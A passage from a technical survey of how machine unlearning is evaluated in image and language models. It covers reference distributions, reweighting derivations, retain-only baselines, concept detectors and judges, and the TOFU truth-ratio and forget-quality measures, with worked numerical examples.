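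5. The data support a true zero. If the unlearned model shows the concept in one output out of 1,000 and the reference never does, there is a 90% chance that 100 outputs from each will give identical results.
6. The outputs stand for the model itself. A developer could leave the weights as they are and add a filter that replaces every Van Gogh before anyone sees it.

Premise 1 allows the reference to show the concept sometimes, as long as it does so no more often than a model that never learned it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns against treating a model trained only on the retain set as a gold standard, partly because that set may contain information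 that correlates with the forget set.

Premises 2 and 3 can be confused because both concern something the concept measure overlooks. Premise 2 fails if the measure gives the wrong value to an output that shows the concept. Premise 3 can fail even if the measure is right about every output, because people can sometimes infer the concept from other features or from how often those features appear.

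If all six premises hold, a measured zero implies that the concept has been removed. The measured zero is a true zero (premise 5), so the concept values are equally frequent under the unlearned model and the reference for every tested prompt. Those values are correct (premise 2) and the reference lacks the concept (premise 1), so the unlearned model shows the concept no more often than a model that never learned it. The rest of its output doesn't reveal the concept either (premise 3). Both points also hold for untested prompts (premise 4), and a model whose outputs never reveal the concept does not contain it (premise 6).

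### Which premises each claim needs

Few developers need all six premises, because few need to make all three claims: that ordinary prompts don't produce the concept, that no prompt does, and that training the model to produce it again is no easier than training a model that never learned it.

| Premise | Ordinary-prompt claim | Any-prompt claim | Weights claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference lacks the concept | yes | yes | yes |
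| 2. The measure captures the concept | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Other changes do not carry it | if indirect clues matter | if indirect clues matter | yes |
| 4. The tested prompts are representative | of ordinary prompts | of every possible prompt | of every possible prompt |
| 5. The data support a true zero | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The outputs stand for the model | no | no | yes |

Whether the first two claims need premise 3 depends on why the developer wants the concept removed. If an artist objects to imitations of her style, it hardly matters that the lighting in the model's pictures reveals something about her work, because none of the pictures imitate it. If a patient wants a model to forget a diagnosis, the removal has failed if readers can work out the diagnosis from the model's answers, even when no answer states it.

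The any-prompt claim needs the same premises as the ordinary-prompt claim, but they are much harder to satisfy. The tester can't sample every prompt, so premise 4 has to rest on an argument about prompts in general or on a determined search for exceptions. The reference model also has to lack the concept under every prompt. Someone who fits an artificial word to a set of Van Gogh's pictures might get something like his style out of a model that never learned it, and a match with the reference would then show only that both models can be made to imitate the style equally easily. The classifier also has to judge images quite unlike those it was trained on.

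Both claims are about the model's outputs, not what is inside it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish suppression, which keeps content out of a model's outputs, from removal, which takes the effect of training data out of its parameters. The filter in the example for premise 6 only suppresses content. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes suppression methods that act on the prompt, on the network's intermediate values or on the scores it uses to pick the next fragment of text. Any of these methods might make the ordinary-prompt claim true, and a very thorough one might make the any-prompt claim true, without removing anything.

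Outputs are weak evidence about what a model contains. Lu and colleagues point out that an image model produces a coherent picture even when the prompt is a string of random letters. So if a prompt for Van Gogh's style produces a coherent picture of something else, that is no evidence either way about whether the model still has the style. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the internal representations of unlearned image classifiers with those of a population of retrained ones, and concludes that success on outputs does not guarantee the kind of forgetting that retraining would produce.

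The weights claim needs its own premise because of the data-processing inequality. A model's weights and the prompt determine the distribution of its outputs, and the concept measure turns each output into a concept value. Either step can hide a difference between two models but cannot create one. If the unlearned weights had exactly the same distribution as the weights of a model trained without the concept, anything calculated from them would match too, including the time needed to relearn the forget set, which Hsu and colleagues list as a possible readout function.

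For this reason, Golatkar and colleagues try to match the weights themselves. They derive an edit that makes the KL divergence between the two distributions of weights exactly zero, but only if the training loss is quadratic in the weights and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Real neural networks meet neither condition, so the practical version of their method adds noise to the weights to cover the remaining difference. Too much noise makes the model useless, and they report that removing more information about a class lowers the model's accuracy.

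Weights close to a retrained model's are no substitute for an exact match. Feng and colleagues argue that, for a generative model, such closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for suppressing the concept in its outputs. Most testers therefore measure outputs. But the data-processing inequality works in only one direction, so a zero divergence for concept values doesn't limit how much the weights may differ.

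## Choosing the distribution to compare with

Premise 1 is that the reference distribution lacks the concept. Testers can choose among four kinds of target: a model retrained without the concept's examples, the original model's output for a substitute concept, the original distribution reweighted against the concept, or only an upper limit on how often the concept may appear. An edited model can match one of these exactly and still be far from the others.

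For example, suppose a developer wants to remove a fact from a model. Asked a multiple-choice question about the fact, the model gives the right answer, A, 94% of the time and each of three wrong answers 2% of the time. A model that never learned the fact, and can't work it out from anything else, would give each answer 25% of the time. The table shows what each target requires. In the last two rows, the right answer is limited to 5%.

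| Target | A (right) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the edit | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Retain-only model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Output for a substitute, here answer B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original distribution, reweighted | 5% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Upper limit only | at most 5% | any | any | any |

### Never giving the answer and never having known it

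A stricter developer might lower the limit toward 0%. The reweighted target then approaches one third for each wrong answer, so someone who suspects that the developer suppressed the right answer can find it by asking the question repeatedly and seeing which option never comes up. A model with no information about the question would pick the four options equally often and would leave out one or more of them in 20 answers only about 1.3% of the time, so 20 answers are usually enough.

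The KL divergence of this model from the ignorant one is ln(4/3), or about 0.29 nats, which is also the average information a single response gives about the right answer. The divergence in the other direction is infinite. Overwriting the fact with a wrong answer reveals much less. If the developer picked B at random from the wrong answers, someone who sees B every time can rule out B but learns nothing more by asking again.

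For facts, premise 1 must therefore require the reference to give the right answer exactly as often as a model that never learned it, because giving it less often is also a clue to the answer. For styles, it is usually enough that the reference imitates the style no more often than such a model would by accident, since an artist who objects to imitations loses nothing if there are fewer of them.

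Some edits push a model's accuracy below the level of guessing. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* tested six methods on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One method trains the model to give a wrong option for each forget question. The study measures the gap between the edited model's accuracy and the retain-only model's on the forget set and on the retain set, then adds the two gaps. For LLaVA on the MMBench benchmark, the wrong-option method's gaps totaled 1.49 at the highest learning rate. The retain-only model scored 81% and 96% on the two sets, so the edited model must have averaged about 14%. Guessing among at most four options would get at least 25%.

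### The output for a substitute concept

Kumari and colleagues' method uses the second kind of target. It trains the model to give the same output for the Van Gogh prompt as for a plain painting prompt. This takes little extra work because the original model already supplies the reference. Whether the reference lacks the concept depends on the substitute prompt. The original model might produce something like a Van Gogh when asked for "a painting of a starry night", even though the prompt doesn't name him. A tester can check this by measuring how often the concept appears in the original model's outputs for the substitute prompt.

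It is harder to justify choosing one substitute over another. George and colleagues object that fixed substitutes can be unstable or biased toward a particular meaning, and they cite earlier work in which damage to neighboring concepts built up as a developer removed one concept after another. Also, if the name "Van Gogh" never appeared in a model's training data, nothing in that data would teach the model to treat the name as a synonym for "painting". A divergence of zero from this target shows that the developer's substitution worked, but not that the model behaves as if it had never learned the style.

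### Reweighting the original distribution

George and colleagues avoid choosing a substitute. They ask for the distribution closest to the original model among all those that keep evidence of the concept below a limit. Let P be the original model's distribution and E(y) ≥ 0 the evidence for the concept in output y. The problem is to minimize KL(Q‖P), averaged over prompts, while keeping the average evidence under Q at or below a limit c. The solution is the reweighted distribution described earlier,

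R(y | x) = P(y | x) exp(−βE(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x and β ≥ 0 depends on the limit.

To see why, take the logarithm of the solution and substitute it into the definition of KL(Q‖P). For any distribution Q and any prompt,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖R) − β × (average evidence under Q) − ln Z(x).

We average over prompts and choose β so that the average evidence under R is exactly c. The first term is never negative, and the middle term is at least −βc because every permitted Q has average evidence of at most c. The smallest possible value is therefore −βc minus the average of ln Z(x), and only Q = R reaches it. If the original model already meets the limit, β is zero and R is the original model.

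Reweighting preserves the relative proportions of outputs that show no evidence of the concept, which protects the rest of the model's behavior. But a model without the concept might not have those proportions. Suppose the original model gives the right answer, A, 94% of the time, and the wrong answers B, C and D 4%, 1% and 1% of the time. Reweighting it until A falls to 25% raises B to 50% and C and D to 12.5% each. B is still four times as likely as C or D, although the model may have learned that ratio from the same examples that taught it A.

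The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so β is the same for every prompt. If E is either 1 or 0, reweighting multiplies the odds of the concept by exp(−β). The β of about 5.0 that reduces one prompt's rate from 76% to 2% also reduces another's from 1% to about 1 in 15,000. A model that never learned Van Gogh's style would not be expected to produce it at such different rates for the two prompts.

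The derivation also doesn't determine the limit. Premise 1 requires the rate of a model that never learned the concept. For a question with four options, 25% is a reasonable guess, but for a painter's style, a tester would have to retrain a model without that style to find the rate.

The quality of the target depends on how well E measures evidence of the concept. In George and colleagues' version, E rises exponentially once an image's similarity to the concept passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.22, the edit removed Pikachu from 99% of images, while recognition was 76% for related concepts and 88% for general ones. Without the threshold, the edit removed Pikachu completely, but recognition fell to 8% for related concepts and 49% for general ones, because nearly every image is slightly similar to Pikachu and so received a penalty.

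George and colleagues compared reweighting with Kumari and colleagues' method. For four objects, reweighting had a higher removal rate, 97% against 61%, but a lower recognition rate for related concepts, 72% against 91%. For three styles, the two methods were close on both measures. George and colleagues also estimated each edited model's Jeffreys divergence from a retain-only model, using a score called FADE. Their method had the lowest average for styles, at 130. Unified Concept Editing came second at 138, although it had removed the styles from only 29% of images, so a relatively low score on complete outputs is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

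### Far from one distribution and close to another

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask for distance from unwanted material as well as closeness to wanted material. They edit the training data instead of the model. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, p₂ the distribution of the data to keep, and p the distribution after the edit. The two conditions are

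KL(p₁‖p) ≥ a and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ b.

They work out which combinations of a and b are possible when all three distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance. KL is then proportional to the squared distance between two means, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Let K = KL(p₁‖p₂). If a is no larger than K, the developer can simply use the wanted distribution, and b can be zero. If a is larger, the edited distribution has to move past the wanted one, directly away from the unwanted one, and the smallest possible b is

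b = (√a − √K)².

If K is 2 nats, a model can be 2 nats from the unwanted data without losing any closeness to the wanted data. At a distance of 4.5 nats it loses 0.5 nats of closeness, and at 8 nats it loses 2.

The multiple-choice question has the same structure, although it isn't Gaussian. Let p₁ always give the right answer and p₂ give each answer 25% of the time, so K is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If p gives the right answer 5% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the wrong answers, its divergences from p₁ and p₂ are about 3.0 and 0.23. If it never gives the right answer, both are infinite. Moving further from the unwanted distribution therefore helps only up to a point.

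Training a model on edited data that are far from the unwanted data doesn't always make it worse at the unwanted task. Allouah and colleagues prove that the best predictor trained on the edited data has an extra log-loss on the unwanted data of at least *a* minus the KL divergence between the inputs alone. If the two datasets differ only in their inputs, and each input still has the same labels, the bound doesn't guarantee any extra error, so a classifier could handle an unwanted topic as well as before.

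Their experiments also show how much of a concept can survive when a developer removes only some of its examples. They retrained a classifier of toxic comments and measured the share of toxic comments it still caught. They had to delete all the toxic examples to halve that share when deleting at random, but 85% when they started with the examples least like the wanted data. To halve accuracy on pictures of cats, they had to delete 80% at random or 50% selectively. A model retrained on partly edited data like this would not satisfy premise 1 if used as the reference.

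Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restate the two conditions in terms of hypothesis tests. Telling the edited data from the unwanted data must be at least as easy as telling apart one chosen pair of distributions, and telling the edited data from the wanted data must be at least as hard as telling apart a second chosen pair. They prove that these conditions imply those of Allouah and colleagues and also limit total variation. For example, if the second pair consists of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart, the total variation between the edited and wanted data is at most 0.04. The rate at which any yes-or-no test detects the concept can then differ by at most 4 percentage points between them.

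Both frameworks accept a range of distributions. They can show whether an edit is acceptable, but a zero-divergence test requires choosing one distribution from that range as the reference.

### The case against the retain-only model

The main weakness of a retain-only model as a reference is that it may still produce the concept. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image model trained on openly licensed pictures. It produced recognizable images of SpongeBob SquarePants on request, although the paper describes the character as absent from the training data. The character's absence is hard to verify in a large image collection, but the model could also have produced him by combining other things it learned.

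The paper also tests an image classifier retrained without its forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 84% to 33%. But when the classifier gave a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one about 95% of the time, the share of sets that missed it rose only from 6% to 8%. This is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge, since an uncertain classifier can include the right label just by giving a larger set.

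In *Validity-Gated Evaluation*, retain-only models answered 77–85% of the multiple-choice forget questions correctly in the settings tested, because they could infer many answers from other data. The original models answered 95–100% correctly. An edit that lowers accuracy to 50% therefore leaves the model's accuracy well below that of the retain-only models.

Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models can produce the forgotten content and may invent plausible but false answers where they lack evidence. They argue that neither problem counts against the retain-only model as a standard for removing the influence of particular data. If the information is also in the retain set, a correctly edited model should be able to give it. A developer who wants the model to withhold it anyway has a different goal, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a matter of policy.

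Their reply works for the standard they defend, but it limits what a zero divergence shows. The developer can tell the character's owner that the model is no more likely to draw SpongeBob than one trained without the forget set, but not that it has stopped drawing him.

### When a retain-only comparison is valid

A retain-only model can also be a bad reference because of mistakes in the experiment. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* sets three conditions that an experiment must meet before its scores mean anything:

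- The original model must have learned the forget set, scoring at least 15 percentage points higher on it than the retain-only model. Their scores on the retain set must be within 3 points of each other, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set.
- The scoring method must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.
- The training code must carry out the intended procedure.

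The first condition rules out trivial success. If the original model never learned a fact, it already matches the retain-only model on that fact, and the divergence is zero before any edit. On a benchmark of invented personal profiles, the original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions and the retain-only model answered 6.2%. This 12.7-point gap was below the 15-point threshold, so the study excluded the benchmark. The threshold is a judgment, chosen because 15 points is about three standard errors with 100 questions.

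Duplicates violate premise 1 directly. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because each question appears several times with its answers in a different order. A random split therefore leaves copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so a model trained on that set is also trained on questions that should have been held out.

The other two conditions can fail without any warning. One scoring method accepted an answer if the right letter appeared anywhere in it. When the prompt didn't list the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the right letter and 84% for a wrong one. In a separate check of the code, training for one epoch (one pass through the data) cut the gain specific to the forget set from 31 points to 2, and the program still finished normally.

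The retain-only model is a useful control when an experiment meets the conditions. The study trained LLaVA on several orderings of each question's answers, so that it would learn the content and not just the letter. It then retested the edited models on forget questions from the ScienceQA benchmark that they had got wrong in the original order. They answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, while the retain-only model answered only 6% of the questions it had got wrong correctly in every other order. This comparison is needed to tell how much of the 25% came from inference. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge.

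### More than one retrained model

Retraining is random, so even a perfect experiment doesn't produce a unique reference. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore uses a population of retrained models. Any two of these models will usually have a divergence above zero from each other, so even perfect unlearning would not usually produce a full-output divergence of exactly zero from one of them.

Developers often train language models in stages, for example first to follow instructions and later to refuse dangerous requests. The order of these stages can also affect the result of a later edit. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a simple linear model for edits that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent.

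Take two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with weights θ and θ′. A developer applies gradient ascent to both, using the same k forget examples with inputs X and labels z. Each step changes the weights by

θ → θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − z),

where η is the step size. Subtracting the update for θ′ from the update for θ cancels the labels, so the difference Δ between the two models changes by

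Δ → (I + (2η/k) XᵀX) Δ.

Any part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget inputs grows by at least a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is 1.1, that part is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps. The models' predictions also move apart exponentially. Suppose an edited model is successful if the average squared difference between its predictions and a retrained model's is at most ε. Then, by the triangle inequality, the two edited models can't both be successful once the average squared difference between their predictions exceeds 4ε.

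The order of the stages would also affect retraining, so one could argue that each model should have its own target. Yu and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their experiments. They trained five language models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals. They kept the first three in the same order and moved only the refusal stage, which they then tried to unlearn. Without that stage, all four training histories are the same, so the four versions of each model share one retain-only target.

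The results still differed greatly. After one epoch of gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had fallen by 14.9 if the refusal stage came first and by 2.9 if it came last. Forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The order also affected the change in mathematical accuracy, which after gradient ascent differed by as much as 28 percentage points between versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At most one version can match the retain-only model, but Yu and colleagues didn't train that model, so we don't know which version matches it, if any.

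In a smaller experiment, the training order also affected whether an edit removed a meaning or only one way of wording it. Yu and colleagues taught a model two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests and one way of refusing, then made it unlearn one of the agreements. In two of six training orders, the other agreement also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. A test that checks only for that wording could show a match with the reference in all six.

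These results mean that a developer who uses only the forget set can't assume that a method that matched the retain-only model when applied to one model will do so when applied to another trained on the same data. The results don't apply to methods that use the retain set or prepare for deletion during the original training, and they don't show that the retain-only model is the wrong goal.

### Limiting harmful outputs directly

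*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* argues for abandoning the retrained reference. A model that never trained on someone's data might still reveal private information about them. The paper argues that people should prefer a model that did train on the data but is guaranteed to reveal such information only rarely, because users are affected by what a model produces.

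The paper argues that similar weights don't guarantee similar behavior. Flipping the signs of some first-layer weights, a change of at most 2% in the overall weights, lowered the accuracy of the image classifier ConvNeXt-T by 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but a weaker one to the standard definition of unlearning with tolerances ε and δ. That definition compares how likely the edit and retraining are to produce a model from each possible set of models. One such set is "all models that draw SpongeBob", so the definition limits how much more likely the edit is than retraining to produce one of them. The paper also objects that developers can forge evidence of retraining.

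Its alternative scores each output with a grading function and uses a threshold to classify it as an acceptable or unacceptable answer. The edited model must give an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α on retained prompts, and an unacceptable one with probability at least β on forget prompts. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of ordinary requests properly and fail on at least 99% of requests for the forgotten material. Feng and colleagues also start from an upper limit on the concept, but they look for the distribution closest to the original that meets the limit. If closeness is measured by KL divergence, and both the divergence and the limit use averages over the same prompts, the closest distribution that meets the limit is the reweighted one that George and colleagues derive.

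An edit can easily meet a limit on the concept by damaging the model, unless there is also a requirement for the other outputs. George and colleagues tested an edit that only rewarded images without Pikachu. It removed Pikachu from 98% of images, but general recognition fell to 33%, compared with 88% for their own method. The output-control proposal's requirement for retained prompts is meant to prevent this kind of damage.

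A developer can certify the limits with a procedure called learn-then-test, which treats each limit as a hypothesis to check on a separate calibration set. Suppose the developer wants to show that a model reveals private information in fewer than 1% of outputs. The developer generates 1,000 outputs from randomly chosen prompts, and the grader finds 3 that do. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding 3 or fewer would be at most about 1%, so the developer can reject a rate that high with about 99% confidence. This calculation makes no assumption about how the model works, but trying several versions of the model or several thresholds requires a stricter test, since one of them might pass by luck.

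The guarantee assumes that future prompts are like those in the calibration set, and the paper concedes that this can fail when people deliberately search for the forgotten material. The guarantee also depends on the grader, though the paper argues that choosing one at least makes explicit which harm is meant. The paper also accepts that a limit on outputs may not satisfy data-protection law, which is mainly about how companies use personal data, and it recommends separate work on protecting the weights.

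More basically, a limit on outputs doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge. On the multiple-choice question, a model that never learned the fact guesses right 25% of the time, so it fails a requirement to be wrong at least 99% of the time, while a model that knows the answer and always avoids it passes. The paper rejects giving one fixed reply to all forget prompts, because observers could then identify those prompts, but its two requirements don't rule out this kind of avoidance.

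Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding an answer is often enough when the only aim is to control outputs. Their counterexample is a model trained without permission on another model's written solutions to math problems. If the developer made it refuse every problem in the forget set, it would meet a strict limit on those prompts, but it might still solve new problems better because of what it learned from the solutions. To find out, a tester would have to give it problems from outside the forget set and compare its results with those of a model trained without the solutions.

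## Measuring whether an output contains the concept

Premise 2 is that the concept measure captures the concept. Even with a perfect reference, a comparison shows little if the measure gives the wrong value to the outputs that matter. For images, testers use classifiers, scores for how well an image matches a text, or models that answer questions about images. For language models, they often calculate the probability of a prepared answer. With any of these measures, an output can show the concept and still get a low value.

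### Image classifiers

A classifier scores an image against a fixed list of categories, and the tester chooses a rule for turning the scores into a yes or no. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, to look for cassette players in images that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made when asked for them. "Cassette player" was the top category for 5% of the images and among the top five for 97%. The classifier has separate categories for cassettes and tape players, and these probably ranked first instead. A tester who counts only the top category would conclude that the model could hardly draw a cassette player before anyone edited it.

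When a detector gives a confidence score instead of a ranking, the result also depends on the threshold chosen. Pham and colleagues tested a model edited with the ACE method on prompts designed to bring nudity back. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector found nudity for 3.2% of the prompts in one set, and at 0.5 it found none. For a model edited with Unified Concept Editing, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered the detection rate from 49% to 4%.

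Classifiers can also do worse on images from edited models, because those images may be unlike anything in the classifiers' training data. *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure, compared the objects that three detectors found in images with the objects that people had labeled. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from three edited versions, each of which had unlearned bicycles, backpacks, cats or fire hydrants. The score is the number of objects that both the detector and the human identified, divided by the number that at least one of them identified.

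| Detector | Original model | Edited models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 0.970 | 0.678 |
| ShareGPT4V, a captioning model | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| CLIP, an image–text similarity score | 0.965 | 0.507 |

A mistake about any object in the picture lowers these scores, so they are not miss rates for the erased concept. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of editing. All the original model's prompts named the object, while some of the edited models' prompts only described it, which may have produced pictures that are harder to label. Still, a detector's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to its accuracy on images from edited models.

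### Image–text similarity scores

A tester can use CLIP to look for a concept without training a classifier for it. *EMMA* counted an object as present if its CLIP score was above 0.265. In one of its examples, a model that was supposed to have unlearned backpacks produced a picture that people labeled as containing a person, a handbag and a backpack. The CLIP labels were person, handbag, suitcase and book, so a tester using this score would have recorded a successful removal.

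Lowering the threshold would flag more images that contain a backpack, but also more that don't. George and colleagues had this problem when they used CLIP, which rated nearly every image as slightly similar to Pikachu.

For styles, the result also depends on the text the tester scores images against. Suppose the tester uses the whole prompt, "a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan". Pham and colleagues point out that an image with the fox but without the style can get a higher score than an image with some of the style but no proper fox. The score would then rank the second image as the better removal because it lacks a proper fox, even though it keeps some of the style.

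### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so a tester can ask it whether an image contains the concept. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives such a model three images from the unedited image model and one from the edited model, all made with the same prompt. The vision-language model must list the features that show the concept in the first three images, then look for each of them in the fourth. If the fourth image has only a partial resemblance, the model should answer that it doesn't know, so a faint imitation of a style may not get a "yes".

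Moon and colleagues measured the error rates of two judges on images of five cartoon characters and five art movements. The hit rate is the share of images containing the concept in which the judge recognized it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the concept in which the judge wrongly reported it.

| Judge | Styles: hits | Styles: false alarms | Characters: hits | Characters: false alarms |
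|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 82.5% | 4.7% | 83.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76.1% | 9.9% | 85.1% | 0.5% |

Recognition rates vary more between styles than the averages show. InternVL2.5 recognized 92% of Expressionist images and 73% of those in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese woodblock prints. Qwen2.5-VL recognized 58% and 96%, respectively. Two testers who removed ukiyo-e from the same model could therefore report quite different results if one used InternVL2.5 and the other used Qwen2.5-VL. None of the test images came from an edited model, so error rates on images from edited models could be higher.

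A judge may also compare the wrong features. In one published example, the prompt asked for Édouard Manet sitting at an outdoor café, and the judge answered "yes" for style. The judge cited brushstrokes and colors, but also beards and hats, which identify the painter rather than his style.

Pham and colleagues instead had their judge score each image from 0 to 4 for its resemblance to a celebrity, and they reported the average as a percentage. When they removed ten celebrities with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the average was 11.8%. This could mean that about 12% of the images were perfect likenesses and the rest had no resemblance, or that 47% got a score of 1, which the instructions define as almost certainly a different person. Finding out how often the model still generates the celebrity requires the full distribution of scores.

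### TOFU and the truth ratio

For language models, the best-known concept measure comes from a benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built around invented authors. The authors don't exist, so a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The test has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in total.
2. The tester trains a language model on all of them. The retain-only model starts from the same pretrained model but trains without the forget set, which contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).
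3. The developer edits the first model to make it forget those authors.
4. For each question in the forget set, the tester calculates a "truth ratio" under the edited model and under the retain-only model.
5. A statistical test compares the two sets of truth ratios.

The truth ratio compares the probability of wrong answers with the probability of the right one. Let c be a paraphrase of the right answer to question q, and w₁ to w₅ five wrong answers in the same form. Then

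R(q) = [⅕ Σ P(wᵢ | q)^(1/|wᵢ|)] / P(c | q)^(1/|c|),

where |c| is the number of tokens, or text fragments, in the answer. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

One question is about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro writes. The paraphrase of the correct answer gives her primary literary genre as historical fiction, and one wrong answer gives it as romance. Suppose a model that has learned the answer assigns a typical probability per token of 0.8 to the paraphrase and 0.4 on average to the wrong answers. The truth ratio is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If a model has no information about the answer, it doesn't favor the paraphrase, and the ratio is around 1.

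Maini and colleagues give two reasons for using a ratio. First, a model may refuse to answer, or answer wrongly, while the right answer remains the more probable one. Second, two retain-only models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither was trained on it.

The comparison in the last step is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of forget questions with a truth ratio of at most t. The test finds the largest gap between the two models' shares,

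D = max |F_edited(t) − F_retain(t)|, over all values of t,

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the "forget quality". Before any unlearning, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a 10% forget set, so the test easily distinguished the two models. Many papers report its base-10 logarithm, which is 0 at best and about −1.3 at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A value above the threshold means only that the test found no difference, and whether it could have found one depends on the number of questions.

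The test pools all the questions, so differences on individual questions can cancel out, as they can when a tester pools prompts. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, two quite different language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi, were trained on the same data, and comparing their truth ratios on that data gave a p-value of 0.90. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that two models treat each question alike.

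### A better score with the answers intact

Forget quality also depends heavily on the wording of the prepared answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it forget 1% of the data. The logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03. But when they asked the edited model about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the invented authors, it still repeated the training data word for word, saying that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

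The discrepancy arises because forget quality was calculated with paraphrased answers. The edited model and the retain-only model gave the paraphrases similar probabilities, but the edited model still gave the original wording a very high probability. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, forget quality fell to −31.05. It also fell when they made the same substitution for a 10% forget set.

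This edited model failed the test, since its score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000009, far below 0.05. The experiment shows that forget quality can improve greatly while the model still recites the answers, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to rank methods. No model in the experiment both recited the answers and scored near zero, but the calculation doesn't rule this out because it doesn't use the original wording.

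Scoring the original answers instead could fail to detect that a model has lost the wording but kept the fact, because training raises the probability of the exact training text above that of other correct wordings. Maini and colleagues chose paraphrases for this reason. A tester could calculate forget quality for several wordings and report the worst score. Cho and colleagues consider even this inadequate because the same content can return in so many forms, so they propose using FADE to compare the models' complete outputs.

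They raise a similar objection to style classifiers, but with weaker support. After two edits meant to remove Van Gogh's style, a classifier did not detect the style in 98% and 100% of images. The figure was 99% for a model that had never seen the style. The classifier may have been right about all three models, in which case any differences between them lie in other features of the images.

### How researchers use TOFU now

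TOFU was still widely used in 2026, but "forgetting on TOFU" no longer referred to a single measurement. *TULIP* (2026) reports the original forget quality and applies the same calculation to questions about a sales contract. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates the p-value. *EvoMU* (2026) measures forgetting by the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and how easily special prompts can extract the answer.

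*Replay What Matters* (2026) keeps the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but computes the truth ratio with the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities instead of the ordinary mean. Suppose the typical probability per token is 0.5 for the right answer, 0.46 for one plausible wrong answer and 0.01 for each of the other four. The ordinary mean of the wrong answers is 0.10, so the truth ratio is 0.20. The geometric mean is about 0.02, which makes the ratio 0.04. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

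Researchers have also begun to test the measures. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) examined 12 of them on versions of a small Llama model, some trained on the target knowledge and some not. It defines a measure's faithfulness as the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it, so a useless measure would score 0.5. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test of 13 measures on LLaVA, a model that also accepts images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the most faithful. The truth ratio on its own scored 0.814, so if the definition is the same, it ranks nearly one pair in five in the wrong order. But compressing the model or briefly training it further affected the truth ratio less than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, had the best overall score.

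### How much a concept covers

Every concept measure needs a boundary between outputs that show the concept and outputs that don't, and the concept's name alone doesn't provide one. Pham and colleagues argue that a keyword such as "Barack Obama" picks out only a small part of what a model associates with him. They added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt for a church inside Stable Diffusion 1.4. At a noise level of 0.3, a classifier still had "church" among its top five categories for 91% of images, compared with 100% without noise. Many inputs near the original prompt therefore also produce a church.

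Their editing results support the same conclusion. Training an edit on 20 prompts per celebrity, with the person in different situations, worked better than training on the name alone. With ACE, the judge's average score for resemblance to the ten celebrities was 13.5% with the 20 prompts and 29.5% with the name alone.

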